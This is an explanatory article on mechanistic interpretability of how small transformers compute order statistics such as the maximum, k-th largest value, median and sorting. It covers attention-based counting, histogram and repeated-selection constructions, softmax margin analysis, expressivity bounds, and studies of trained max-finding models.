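# How transformer models compute order statistics such as top-k and k-th largest values

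## What order statistics are, and which parts of a transformer could compute them

An order statistic is the value at a given rank in a list, such as the largest number, the second largest or the median. Ordinary software finds one by comparing elements and sorting them. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, multiplies vectors by matrices, takes weighted averages and passes the results through simple nonlinear functions. It has no instruction for comparing or sorting. Yet small transformers learn to sort from examples alone, and they make almost no mistakes on lists like the ones they trained on.

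How transformers compute order statistics is a question for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into steps that a person can follow. Ranking is a good test case because the right answer is unambiguous except when there are ties, and because researchers can compare what they find in the weights with known algorithms from computer science.

### Ranks, values and positions

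An element's rank is its place when a list is sorted from largest to smallest. The list (7, 3, 9, 5) sorts to 9, 7, 5, 3, so 9 has rank 1 and 3 has rank 4. The maximum is the value at rank 1, and the k-th largest is the value at rank k, so the second largest here is 7. The top-k is the set of the k largest elements; for k = 2 it is {9, 7}. The argmax is the position of the maximum in the original list, which is 3 in this example because 9 comes third. The second-largest number, 7, is at position 1. *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), includes a family trained to find the position of the second-largest number, under the name "2nd argmax".

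The median is the middle value, but a list of four has no single middle value, so the usual convention is to average the two central ones. Here they are 7 and 5, which gives 6. Because 6 is not in the list, it is not strictly an order statistic. If a 1 is added to the list, the median is the third largest of the five numbers, which is 5, and this is an order statistic.

Statisticians usually rank elements from the smallest up. Papers on attention often rank them from the largest down, as *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* (2026) does, and all the ranks below follow that convention. The k-th largest of n elements is the (n − k + 1)-th smallest.

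Nobody has to sort a list to find a rank. An element's rank is one plus the number of elements larger than it:

$$\text{rank}(x_i) = 1 + \#\{\,j : x_j > x_i\,\}$$

Two elements of the example exceed 5, so 5 has rank 3. This version of the definition needs only comparisons between pairs, and a transformer's attention layers work on pairs.

Ties make order statistics ambiguous. In (9, 9, 5) the second largest value is 9 if copies count separately and 5 if they do not. The counting formula gives both nines rank 1 and the five rank 3, so no element has rank 2. Argmax is ambiguous too, since positions 1 and 2 both hold the maximum. Experimenters mostly choose data that avoids ties. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) uses lists of integers drawn without replacement, so no number occurs twice in a list. ARC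 used real numbers drawn from a bell curve, where an exact tie has probability zero. Near-ties can still occur, and they are often harder inputs.

### Two properties of a correct procedure

Reordering a list does not change its order statistics. The second largest of (3, 5, 7, 9) is 7, as before. (An argmax does move, but only because it follows its element to the new position.)

The other property is that applying an increasing function to every element applies the same function to the k-th largest value. Cubing turns (7, 3, 9, 5) into (343, 27, 729, 125), whose second largest value is 343, the cube of 7. The mean lacks this property, because the original list has mean 6 but the cubes have mean 306 rather than 216, the cube of 6. The median of an even-length list also lacks it, because it averages the two middle values.

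These two properties nearly define order statistics. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, states that a function of n real numbers is the k-th order statistic for some k if it ignores their order, commutes with every increasing one-to-one map of the real line onto itself, and never falls when an input rises. (Continuity can replace the condition about rising inputs.) The condition about rising inputs also settles the argument about ties. If only distinct values count, the second largest of (9, 8, 5) is 8, but raising the 8 to 9 lowers the answer to 5. So only the reading that counts copies gives an order statistic in Marichal's sense.

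The second property is hard for a trained network to satisfy, because a correct procedure can use only the order of the numbers and must ignore the size of the gaps between them. For example, replacing a widely spaced list with consecutive integers in the same order leaves its ranks unchanged.

### The parts of a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The models relevant here have the same parts but are far smaller, often one or two layers deep.

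A token is one item of the input, and the token embedding is a learned vector that represents it. Each position in the list carries a running total called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Layers read from the stream and add their results back, but the stream itself does no processing.

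Attention heads move information between positions. At each position a head computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v from the residual stream. The attention score for a pair of positions is the scaled dot product of the query at one and the key at the other, and a function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

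Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The head's output at position i is the average of the value vectors, weighted by these weights and multiplied by one more matrix.

Softmax attention can approximate the maximum of a list but never quite reaches it. Suppose that a head scored each element of (7, 3, 9, 5) by the number itself. The 9 would receive about 86.5% of the attention and the 7 about 11.7%, and the weighted average of the four numbers would be 8.69. Doubling all the scores raises the 9's share to about 98% and the average to 8.96. The average approaches the maximum as the margin grows. The margin is the difference between the score of the correct element and that of its strongest competitor, and doubling the scores raised it from 2 to 4.

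Elhage and colleagues split each attention head into two matrix products that researchers can examine separately. The QK circuit determines which tokens the head attends to, and the OV circuit determines what an attended token adds to the output. In the first layer, each circuit is a table with one row and one column per token in the vocabulary. Such a table has about 2.5 billion entries for a language model with some 50,000 tokens. Gatmiry and colleagues used the integers from 1 to 512 as the vocabulary in some of their experiments, which gives a table of 262,144 entries. Much of the appeal of number tasks is that a person can see a whole table of this size in a single image.

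After attention comes the MLP, a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. It cannot compare two list elements until attention has brought information about both to the same position. Once that has happened, comparison is easy. The standard nonlinearity, ReLU, replaces negative numbers by zero, and

$$\max(a, b) = b + \text{ReLU}(a - b)$$

so a single ReLU unit and an addition are enough to take the larger of two numbers. ARC relied on this identity to decode parts of a network that finds the second-largest number, though that network was a recurrent one, which reads its list one element at a time, and not a transformer.

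A final matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score for each possible answer, and the model predicts the answer with the highest logit.

Most of these models also have a causal mask, which sets the attention scores for all later positions to minus infinity, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In (7, 3, 9, 5), the position of the 3 can attend only to the 7 and the 3. Only the last position, or a separator token placed after the list, can attend to every element, so the answer has to come from there.

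A correct procedure must work regardless of the order of the list and the size of the gaps between its values. The transformer architecture guarantees the first only in some cases, and never the second. A weighted sum does not depend on the order of its terms, which is why Vaswani and colleagues had to add positional encodings, extra vectors that mark each token's place. Without these encodings, which Gatmiry and colleagues left out, a one-layer model that answers at a separator gives the same output for any ordering of the list. With a second layer, this guarantee no longer holds, because the mask has by then made each position's vector depend on the tokens before it. Softmax weights depend on how far apart the scores are, so training has to find scores that keep the right element ahead even when its neighbours are close.

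To test whether a behaviour depends on a particular component, researchers use ablation, which means deleting or replacing the component's output and checking whether the behaviour survives. When Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second attention layer from their trained sorting models, some still sorted perfectly and others fell to roughly zero accuracy, although all had been equally accurate before. Ablation doesn't show what a component computes. To investigate that, researchers can use a probe, a small model trained to read some quantity, such as the largest number so far, from the network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it takes an intervention to show whether the network uses it.

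### Numbers as tokens and numbers as quantities

A transformer can receive the number 7 in two ways. If 7 is a token, the model uses it as an index to look up a vector in the embedding table. These vectors are random at the start of training, so nothing in them places 7 between 6 and 8, and the model has to learn the order from examples.

In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model* (2025), models learned a sorting task without ever receiving the numerical values. Their average attention weights ended up following the numerical order of the tokens, though more closely in some models than in others. One highly accurate model had a much wider spread of weights for each token than the model whose weights followed the order best, and its weights put tokens in the wrong order more often.

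If a number is given to the network as a real value, the network multiplies it by learned weights, so 7.2 falls between 7 and 7.5 from the first step of training. ARC's networks take their input in this form. The network then doesn't have to learn the order of the numbers, but the inputs no longer form a finite set, and two numbers can be as close together as the computer's precision allows.

This difference affects what researchers can conclude from a finding. A token model has a fixed vocabulary, so a researcher can check every pair of numbers in it. But a fixed vocabulary also means the model can succeed by learning a separate adjustment for each number, without necessarily learning a general notion of "larger". Researchers also mostly can't use the test with cubes, because a model whose vocabulary stops at 100 cannot take 343 as an input.

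### Algorithm or approximation

In the literature on these models, an algorithm is a procedure that someone can write down without listing the weights and that gives the right answer on every list the input format allows. Its steps must also match steps in the network. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a language for describing such procedures. Its "select" operation marks the pairs of positions that satisfy a condition, and "aggregate" averages the marked values. Together these represent attention, while elementwise operations represent the MLP. The paper's example programs include sorting. Hand-built ranking programs of this kind show that a transformer could rank numbers, but not whether training leads it to do so. Because softmax gives every unmasked competitor a little weight, a claim that a model "runs" an algorithm means that its errors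 stay negligible over some range of list lengths and gaps between values.

A shortcut is a procedure that works on most inputs resembling the training data but is not the general rule. This is different from memorising answers. Gatmiry and colleagues generated fresh lists throughout training, from a space so large that a model would almost never see the same list twice. Some of their models still learned something like a shortcut: they sorted random lists perfectly but could not sort a shuffled run of consecutive integers. A random draw from a large vocabulary almost never produces such a run, so ordinary test accuracy did not reveal the problem. These models got the ranking right only when the gaps were large enough.

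On the algorithmic view, trained models contain a compact ranking procedure that a person can, with enough work, read off the weights. One argument for this view is that no network has room to store the answers for every possible list, while a short rule covers them all. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) provides some direct evidence. It describes a method that recovered short programs from small transformers that stayed accurate on inputs longer than those in training. The method did not succeed on models that failed on longer inputs, which fits the view but also limits it to models that generalise.

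On the approximation view, training produces whatever fits the training distribution. The training loss is computed on sampled lists, so a kind of list that almost never comes up has almost no influence on the weights. The trained network may appear to rank typical inputs and yet have no clean description. ARC's researchers found some support for this view in a network of only 432 parameters that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. They could explain parts of how it works but could not account for its overall accuracy. However, they would have had the same difficulty if the network used an algorithm that nobody has yet worked out, so their result doesn't settle the question.

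A single model may also combine an algorithm with a heuristic. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) studies a different task, deciding whether a path connects two nodes in a graph, and finds both components inside the same model. The choice of training graphs shifts the balance between them. If ranking works the same way, the useful question about a given model is over what range of inputs its ranking procedure stays accurate.

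The algorithmic and approximation views predict the same scores on lists like those used in training. Their predictions differ for lists that are twice as long or whose numbers are close together. They also differ for a second model trained from a different seed, the random starting point of a training run. Under the algorithmic view, we would expect that model to learn the same procedure, while the approximation view gives no reason to expect this.

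## Ways to build ranking and selection into attention layers

To claim that a trained model ranks numbers with an algorithm, a researcher needs a candidate algorithm to compare it with. Researchers have designed several by choosing a transformer's weights by hand instead of training them. Most of these designs compare all pairs and count, build a histogram, or take the maximum repeatedly. All three methods can find the second largest number in (7, 3, 9, 5), which is 7, but they differ in the number of layers, the width and the numerical precision they need.

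### Comparing and counting

An element's rank is one plus the number of larger elements, so a head that compares pairs can find the rank by counting the larger ones. Softmax makes counting awkward because a head that attends equally to several elements returns their average, which doesn't show how many there were. The usual remedy is to put a special start token before the list and have every position attend to it along with the elements it selects.

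Suppose that at each position the head gives a score of 100 to the start token and to every larger element, and a score of 0 to everything else. If c elements are larger, then c + 1 positions share almost all of the attention equally, and the start token's weight is

$$a_{\text{start}} = \frac{1}{1 + c}$$

If the start token's value vector carries a 1 and all the others carry a 0, the head outputs this weight as a number. For the example list:

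| Element | Larger elements | c | Start token's weight | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7, 9, 5 | 3 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 9 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 7, 9 | 2 | 1/3 | 3 |

An MLP then recovers the count as c = 1/a − 1. In the second layer, a head attends to the position with rank 2 and copies its number, 7. In RASP the whole procedure takes three lines, in which `selector_width` is the operation that counts how many positions a selection contains:

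```
larger = select(tokens, tokens, >)
rank   = selector_width(larger) + 1
answer = aggregate(select(rank, k, ==), tokens)
```

Weiss and colleagues wrote a similar program that sorts a whole list. For each element, it counts the smaller elements and uses that count as the element's position in the output, starting from 0. For the example list (7, 3, 9, 5), the counts are 2, 0, 3 and 1, so the output is (3, 5, 7, 9). Equal elements would otherwise end up in the same position, so the program also counts an equal element as smaller if it comes earlier in the list. For (9, 9, 5), this gives counts of 1, 2 and 0.

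RASP can also count without a start token. The head then always includes the first element of the list in its selection and reads off that element's weight. A second head checks whether the first element belonged in the selection, and the MLP corrects the count accordingly.

Weiss and colleagues' compiler calculates how many layers and heads a program needs (two layers with one head each for sorting), but it doesn't produce weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that does. In its sorting model, the first attention layer and MLP do the counting, the second attention layer moves each number to its place, and the last MLP does nothing. Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100 so that unselected elements get negligible weight. The vocabulary and the maximum length are fixed, so the start token's weight can only be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the compiler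 fits the first MLP to exactly these values.

Tracr could not compile the tie-break as Weiss and colleagues wrote it, because the rule joins conditions with "or". If one head adds the score tables of two conditions, positions score 2 where both conditions hold and 1 where only one does. After multiplication by 100, the positions with the lower score get almost no attention, so the head computes "and" instead. Lindner and colleagues proved that, except in special cases, no choice of scores solves this problem when the two conditions depend on separate inputs. Their program for lists with duplicates instead adds a small multiple of each element's position to its value before sorting. For example, it could sort (9, 9, 5) as (9.0, 9.1, 5.2).

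Recovering the count takes more computation on long lists. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) analysed a closely related design, in which a token attends to copies of itself and an MLP works out the number of copies from the attention output. They proved that an MLP with ReLU units needs a width of at least order n to compute 1/x precisely enough to tell apart all counts up to n. Large counts require high precision because their weights are close together. For example, 1/99 and 1/100 differ by only about 0.0001.

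However, a model that selects only one fixed rank can avoid this problem. However long the list is, the start token's weight is 1 at the largest element, 1/2 at the second largest, and 1/3 at the third largest. To find the second largest, a few ReLU units can mark the position where the weight is close to 1/2 without computing the other ranks. This doesn't help with the median, because its rank grows with the length of the list.

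### What the causal mask breaks

This construction requires every position to attend to the whole list. RASP allows this by default, but a causal mask limits each position to itself and earlier positions. For (7, 3, 9, 5), the counts of larger elements are then 0, 1, 0 and 2. The 7 and the 9 therefore both get rank 1, and a head that selects rank 2 returns 3, the smallest number in the list.

One fix is to write the list twice. Each element of the second copy can attend to the whole first copy, so it can count correctly as long as the head doesn't attend to other elements of the second copy. The embeddings have to mark which copy a token belongs to, and the input becomes twice as long. Another fix is to add padding tokens after the list, one per element. Each padding token first fetches its element and then does the counting, which takes an extra layer. A third option is to do all the computation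 at a single position after the list, as the histogram construction does.

### Building a histogram

Suppose the vocabulary is the integers from 1 to 9, and each token's value vector is one-hot, with a 1 in the entry for its own number and zeros in the other eight. If the last position attends equally to all four elements of the example, it receives a vector with 1/4 in entries 3, 5, 7 and 9. This is a histogram of the list, divided by the list's length.

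Adding up the entries from the top gives, for each value v, the share of elements that are at least v. This share is 1/4 for 9 and 8, 2/4 for 7 and 6, 3/4 for 5 and 4, and 1 for 3, 2 and 1. The k-th largest element is the largest value whose share reaches k/n. For k = 2 the threshold is 2/4, and the answer is 7. With a vocabulary of the integers from 1 to m, this is the same as counting the values that reach the threshold:

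$$x_{(k)} = \sum_{v=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\#\{j : x_j \ge v\} \ge k\,\big]$$

In the example, the condition holds for the seven values from 1 to 7, so the sum is 7. Ties need no special rule. In (9, 9, 5), both nines count towards v = 9, so the second largest value is 9. Attention only computes an average, and the MLP does all the comparing. One layer is enough because the OV circuit can do the adding up in advance, by giving the 7 a value vector with ones in entries 1 to 7.

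The main drawback is that keeping the values separate requires at least one embedding dimension per number in the vocabulary, so 512 integers need at least 512 dimensions. Yehudai and colleagues studied what happens with fewer dimensions when the task is to count how often the last token occurs in a sequence. With enough dimensions, one layer with one head solves this task exactly. If the vocabulary is at least twice as large as the dimension, then for any choice of embeddings, the histogram method is off by at least order √n on some inputs. Their theorem covers the count of a single token, not a cumulative count, but overlapping embeddings interfere in the same way in both cases.

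The other cost is precision. One more element above v changes the share by only 1/n, so in a list of 100 the MLP may have to tell 0.50 from 0.51. Two ReLU units per value can do this. If z is the share minus (k − ½)/n, then

$$\text{step}(z) = \text{ReLU}(nz + \tfrac12) - \text{ReLU}(nz - \tfrac12)$$

is exactly 1 when at least k elements reach v and exactly 0 otherwise. But the slope of this function is n, and the shares need about log₂ n bits. An MLP with slopes suited to lists of 100 gives blurred answers on lists of 1,000. If lists vary in length, the threshold varies too, and a start token is useful again because its weight tells the MLP how long the list is.

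### Taking the maximum repeatedly

The remaining idea is selection sort, which repeatedly takes the largest element and removes it from consideration. A head whose scores increase with the number first copies the 9 to the last position. In the next layer, the query at that position contains the 9, and every element that is not smaller than 9 receives a large score penalty, so the 7 has the highest score. Finding the k-th largest element this way takes k layers, so a two-layer model could not find any element ranked below the second largest.

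Excluding elements by value also removes every copy of a tied value. In (9, 9, 5), the penalty removes both nines, so the second step returns 5. To remove only one 9, the model has to store its position as well as its value.

RASP as published either selects a position or doesn't, and it gives every selected position equal weight, so it can't express these steps as single attention operations. Weiss and colleagues sketched another operator, `select_best`, that keeps only the highest-scoring of the selected positions. This matches one round of repeated selection and is closer to what softmax attention does with large scores.

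If a model writes its answer one token at a time, it can reuse the same layer for every round. It writes 9, attends to the largest element below the number it just wrote, and writes 7. Depth then no longer limits k, although the model has to write k tokens to reach the k-th largest element. The causal mask doesn't hide any of the list, since every written token comes after it. But errors carry over, because each step starts from the previous result. If each step were correct 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, about 95% of fifty-step runs would be free of errors.

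### How large the margin has to be

These descriptions treat attention as if it could select elements exactly. How close softmax comes to this depends on the margin and on the number of competitors. Suppose that the correct element has score s and each of its m competitors has score s − Δ, so the margin is Δ. The correct element's weight is

$$a = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + m\,e^{s-\Delta}} = \frac{1}{1 + m\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

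This is greater than one half exactly when Δ > log m (the natural logarithm). So to outweigh m equal competitors together, the correct element needs a margin above log m. To get a weight of at least 1 − ε, it needs

$$\Delta \ge \log m + \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

A weight of 99% requires a margin Δ of 5.7 with three competitors and 11.5 with a thousand. If the competitors' scores differ, the same margin over the strongest is still enough, because the others get even less weight.

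A head that scores each number by its own value has a margin of 2 on (7, 3, 9, 5), which is above log 3 ≈ 1.1. On a list with one 9 and twenty 7s, the margin is still 2, but this is below log 20 ≈ 3.0. The weight of the 9 falls to 27%, and the weighted average is 7.54.

The margin doesn't always have to grow with the list. Suppose the list contains distinct integers and each score is β times the integer. The combined weight of the other integers, relative to that of the maximum, is then at most e^(−β) + e^(−2β) + …, which equals 1/(e^β − 1). This is below 1 whenever β > log 2, however long the list is, because integers far below the maximum get very little weight. But longer lists of distinct integers need a larger vocabulary, so the scores have to cover a wider range.

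A counting head also depends on the margin between selected and unselected scores. If u unselected elements each score Δ below the selected ones, they add u·e^(−Δ) to the apparent count, and rounding gives the wrong answer once this reaches about one half. Tracr's factor of 100 would be enough for lists of about 10⁴³ elements, but a trained model with much smaller scores can count accurately only over much shorter lists. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if a model's scores stay within fixed bounds, its attention must eventually spread out as lists grow.

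A construction that works at every length therefore needs an added mechanism. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) examines when softmax can imitate hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring positions. The options it lists include multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the length, rounding, certain kinds of layer normalization, and position embeddings that grow without limit. The paper gives working constructions for the growing factor and the growing position embeddings.

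### How many heads a task needs

Yu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*, studied tasks in which a one-layer transformer has to find several extremes of a list of T elements at once. The targets have the form

$$H(x_1,\dots,x_T) = F_0\Big(\min_{t \in S_1} f_1(x_t),\ \dots,\ \min_{t \in S_D} f_D(x_t)\Big)$$

where each set S_i contains at least a quarter of the positions. Their introductory example is the sum of the maximum and the minimum of a list. Here D = 2, since a maximum is a minimum with the sign reversed.

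Their main theorem has an upper and a lower bound. With D heads of dimension 2 each, a number of parameters proportional to 1/ε^γ is enough to stay within ε of the target on every input. The exponent γ describes how hard it is for ordinary two-layer networks to approximate F₀ and the f_i, and it does not depend on T. With s heads of dimension n, where s is smaller than D, the number of parameters must grow at least as fast as 1/ε^k, with

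$$k = \frac{T/4 - s - D + 1}{(n+1)s + 1} - 1$$

For D = 2 and a single head of dimension 2, this exponent is T/16 − 1.5. For lists of 128 elements it is 6.5, so halving the error multiplies the lower bound by about 90. For lists of 24 or fewer elements it is zero or negative, so the bound rules nothing out.

The lower bound assumes embeddings of length at most 1, weights no larger than 1 in magnitude, and a two-layer feed-forward network after attention. It also assumes no layer normalization, though Yu and colleagues conjecture that the bound would still hold with it. Each f_i must have a single minimum, at a different point for each i, with positive curvature there, and F₀ must depend on all D minima. Taken literally, these conditions exclude the introductory example, because x and 1 − x are linear and so have no curvature.

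Intuitively, a head can focus on one extreme at a time. With too few heads, no head attends to some part of the input, so lists that need different answers produce almost the same attention output. The MLP then needs many parameters to separate them. Yu and colleagues also trained one-layer models on a sum of four maxima, each over a different projection of the inputs. The error grew with list length when the models had fewer than four heads and stayed flat when they had four or more. They reported the best result from several seeds because they wanted to measure what the architecture can express rather than how a typical run turns out.

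The second largest element can be written in a similar form, as the smallest of the T maxima obtained by leaving out one position at a time. But then D equals T, which makes the lower bound vacuous, so the theorem doesn't give a head count for this element.

A single head can also avoid the bound if its dimension is at least T times the dimension of one input. It can then copy the whole list into one vector, and a five-layer feed-forward network can do the remaining computation. Ranking a copied list can take fairly little computation. *The Median is Easier than it Looks* (2026) approximates the median with a ReLU network of constant depth and linear width. The main drawback is that the residual stream must be wide enough to hold every element.

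*Transformer Heads Looking for Order* (van Doornmalen, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, September 2026) proves a stricter separation for the simpler task of checking whether a string of bits is ordered, meaning that no 1 comes before a 0. One layer with two heads and an output MLP can do this at every length, but one layer with a single head cannot. The width and weights must stay the same for all lengths, while the input embedding may depend on the length in any way.

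In the two-head solution, one head finds the last 0 and the other finds the first 1. For bit x_i at position i in a string of length n, the scores are

$$s^{(1)}_i = in - x_i n^2, \qquad s^{(2)}_i = x_i n^2 - in$$

For 0011, the attention scores are 4, 8, −4, 0 for one head and −4, −8, 4, 0 for the other, so the first head finds the last 0 at position 2 and the second finds the first 1 at position 3. The MLP accepts the string because the first 1 comes immediately after the last 0. For 0101, the heads find positions 3 and 2, and the MLP rejects the string. Strings that contain only zeros or only ones need a separate check. The highest score always exceeds the next by at least n, which is far more than log n, so the softmax averages stay within 0.1 of the true positions.

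The impossibility proof relies on a head's output being a fraction. Once the last bit is fixed, the numerator and denominator are both linear in the other bits. With one head, multiplying by the single denominator turns the MLP's decision into a fixed number of linear inequalities, however long the string is. But van Doornmalen and colleagues show that the number needed to separate ordered strings from all others grows without limit. With two heads there are two denominators, so the inequalities are no longer linear and the argument fails.

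This result applies only to checking the order of a list of zeros and ones, not to putting the list in order. But it shows that even a large MLP can't always make up for a missing attention head.

### Depth and precision

For deeper models, the general limits come from circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the logic circuits that can solve them. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) defines the two relevant classes. AC⁰ contains problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with polynomially many NOT, AND and OR gates, which can have any number of inputs. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which test whether most of their inputs are 1. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that transformers with a constant number of layers can solve only problems in AC⁰ if their numerical precision is fixed, and only problems in TC⁰ if it grows with the input. This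 holds even if their width grows polynomially and they have extra padding tokens.

In a list of zeros and ones, the maximum is the OR of the elements, which is in AC⁰. The k-th largest element for a fixed k is 1 exactly when some k positions all contain ones, which is also in AC⁰. But the median of an odd number of bits is their majority, which is known not to be in AC⁰. So a transformer with fixed precision and a fixed number of layers cannot find the median at every list length. The comparison construction similarly needed only constant precision for a fixed rank, but needed precision that grew with the list length for the median.

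Yehudai and colleagues proved a lower bound for one-layer models that compute how often the most frequent token occurs, which is the maximum of the token counts rather than of the tokens. However large the MLP is, the product of the number of heads, their dimension and their precision must be at least on the order of the vocabulary size or the list length, whichever is smaller. The proof treats attention as a channel that must carry enough information from one half of the list to the other. It doesn't extend to two layers, where every position can pass on its own vector.

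### Why a construction doesn't predict what training finds

Gradient descent may find weights that differ from a construction's but fit the training data equally well, as it did for sorting. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the size their sorting program needs, on lists of up to 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100. The best of four reached 99.96% accuracy, but its attention pattern did not match the program's. They then removed one of the two layers, which should have made the program impossible to run. Average accuracy was still 99.0%, and with two heads in the remaining layer it was 99.9%. Attention in these one-layer models was close to uniform. Weiss and colleagues concluded that the models counted how often each token occurred and worked out the sorted list from the counts, which is the histogram construction.

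Adding a term to the training loss that rewarded the comparison program's attention patterns still got a transformer to imitate the program. The resulting model reached 99.0% accuracy with patterns similar to the program's. So training could produce weights close to the comparison construction, but training on the answers alone had produced a different solution.

Small changes to the architecture can also change the method a model uses. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, trained one-layer models to count how often each token occurs in a ten-token sequence, using a vocabulary of 32 tokens. They distinguished relation-based counting, in which attention compares pairs of tokens, from inventory-based counting, in which the MLP has a unit for every token in the vocabulary. The first corresponds to ranking by comparison and the second to building a histogram,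 except that the models test whether tokens are equal instead of which is larger.

A model with softmax attention, a start token and only two hidden units in its MLP reached 99.9% accuracy, and the start token's weight tracked the count. Without the start token, softmax models came close to 100% only when both the embedding and the MLP were larger than the vocabulary, as inventory-based counting requires. Behrens and colleagues noted that even in the models that compared tokens, the learned weights resembled the hand-built solution but did not match it exactly.

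Behrens and colleagues' model can count with two hidden units, which is consistent with Yehudai and colleagues' proof that recovering a count takes a width of order n, because the two models have different outputs. Yehudai and colleagues' model has to produce the count as a number, while Behrens and colleagues' model selects from a set of possible counts, each with its own column in the final matrix. The final matrix therefore performs the computation that would otherwise need a wide MLP.

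Training can even change a construction that is already in place. Lindner and colleagues trained a single matrix to compress the residual stream of their compiled sorting model into fewer dimensions. They froze all other weights and used a loss that rewarded matching the original output of every layer. The compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones stayed at about 0.8 (1 would mean that they point in the same direction). The original model stored each element's target position as a one-hot vector, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a single number.

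Hand-built solutions also tend to rely on extreme weights, such as Tracr's factor of 100 or scores that grow with n². Yehudai and colleagues argue that when the vocabulary is larger than the embedding dimension, exact counting needs weights so large that training is very unlikely to find them. In their experiments, accuracy dropped at about the point where the vocabulary size exceeded the embedding dimension.

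Impossibility proofs apply to trained models, since training can't find weights that don't exist, but only under the conditions of the proof. The ordered-string theorem is about a single model that works at every length. Van Doornmalen and colleagues point out that at any fixed length, a large enough MLP can memorise the answers. A one-head model trained only on 20-bit strings could therefore get them all right.

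## The case for a readable algorithm: models that find the largest number

Weiss and colleagues' sorting models did not use the procedure their designers had in mind, but models trained to find the largest number in a short list learn a simple one: attend mostly to the largest number and copy it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found this procedure in 151 models that differed only in their seed, and used it to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy. Their study is probably the strongest case for the algorithmic view, and it also measures how far a compact description falls short of the actual weights.

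### The models

Each model has one attention layer with one head and no MLP. Its vocabulary is the integers from 0 to 63, and its embedding has 32 dimensions. The input is a list of four numbers drawn independently, so a number can occur more than once. There is no separator token, so the model answers at the last position of the list. The last number therefore determines the query, and the head has to pick out the largest number whatever the last number is.

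There are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues trained each model on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of the total, so a model could not have succeeded by storing the answers. They chose lists of four because this was the longest length at which they could run a model on every possible list. Mean accuracy over all lists was 0.9992, with a standard deviation of 0.0015 between models. The average error was only 0.0008, about half the standard deviation, which suggests that a few models made most of the mistakes.

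### Attending to the largest number and copying it

The head's scores form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it might attend to. Gross and colleagues applied a singular value decomposition, which writes a table as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, and its singular value measures its size. The largest singular value was about 7,800 and the next about 13, so a single pattern makes up almost the whole table. In that pattern, the column, which depends on the last number, is nearly constant, while the row, which depends on the attended number, rises steadily as that number increases. The head therefore gives higher scores to larger numbers, almost regardless of the last number.

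The attention score rises by 1.236 on average when the attended number rises by 1. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so each number gets about e^1.236 ≈ 3.44 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1.

The OV circuit then copies the attended number to the output. In the circuit's table, a number's entry for its own logit is on average 21.7 higher than its entries for other logits. The last number also reaches the output directly through the residual stream, but this path has little effect beyond slightly favouring large numbers, which are more often the right answer.

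Training made these models ignore the order of the list, although their learned position embeddings would have let them use it. Position changed the scores by only about 0.31 on average, a quarter of the difference in score between neighbouring numbers. When Gross and colleagues set position's contribution to zero, mean accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

Copying fails for the smallest numbers. For numbers from 0 to about 6, the largest entry in the row usually belongs to another number, so attending to a 3 doesn't make 3 the most likely answer. This matters only when the maximum is that small, which is true of 7⁴ = 2,401 lists, or 0.014% of the total. A training set of 384,000 lists would contain about 55 of them. The approximation view predicts such weaknesses where the training data has few examples.

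The models could have found the maximum without selecting it by attention. For example, the head could attend equally to all four elements, and each element could subtract 4 from the logit of every smaller number and 1 from the logit of every larger one. The maximum would lose at most 3, because at most three elements are smaller. Every larger number would lose 4, and every smaller number would lose at least 4 because of the maximum alone, so the maximum would always have the highest logit. Like the histogram construction, this method needs one dimension per number. A model with 32 dimensions could at best approximate it, but training could still have led to such an approximation. All 151 models learned to select by attention instead. This result does not show whether models with a second layer, such as those trained to find the minimum, agree as closely.

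### How many close competitors the maximum can beat

If copying were perfect, each element would add its attention weight to the logit of its own number and to no other. The model would then answer with the number v for which

$$n_v \, e^{1.236\,v}$$

is largest, where $n_v$ is the number of times v occurs in the list. Only repeats can make this rule fail, since without them the largest v always wins.

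The hardest list of four has three copies of the number just below the maximum, as in (41, 40, 40, 40). The margin is 1.236. To outweigh three equal numbers, the maximum needs a margin above log 3 ≈ 1.10, so 41 gets 53% of the attention and the model answers 41. A fourth 40 would raise the required margin to log 4 ≈ 1.39, and the model would answer 40. For numbers two below the maximum, the margin doubles to 2.47, so it would take twelve of them to outweigh the maximum.

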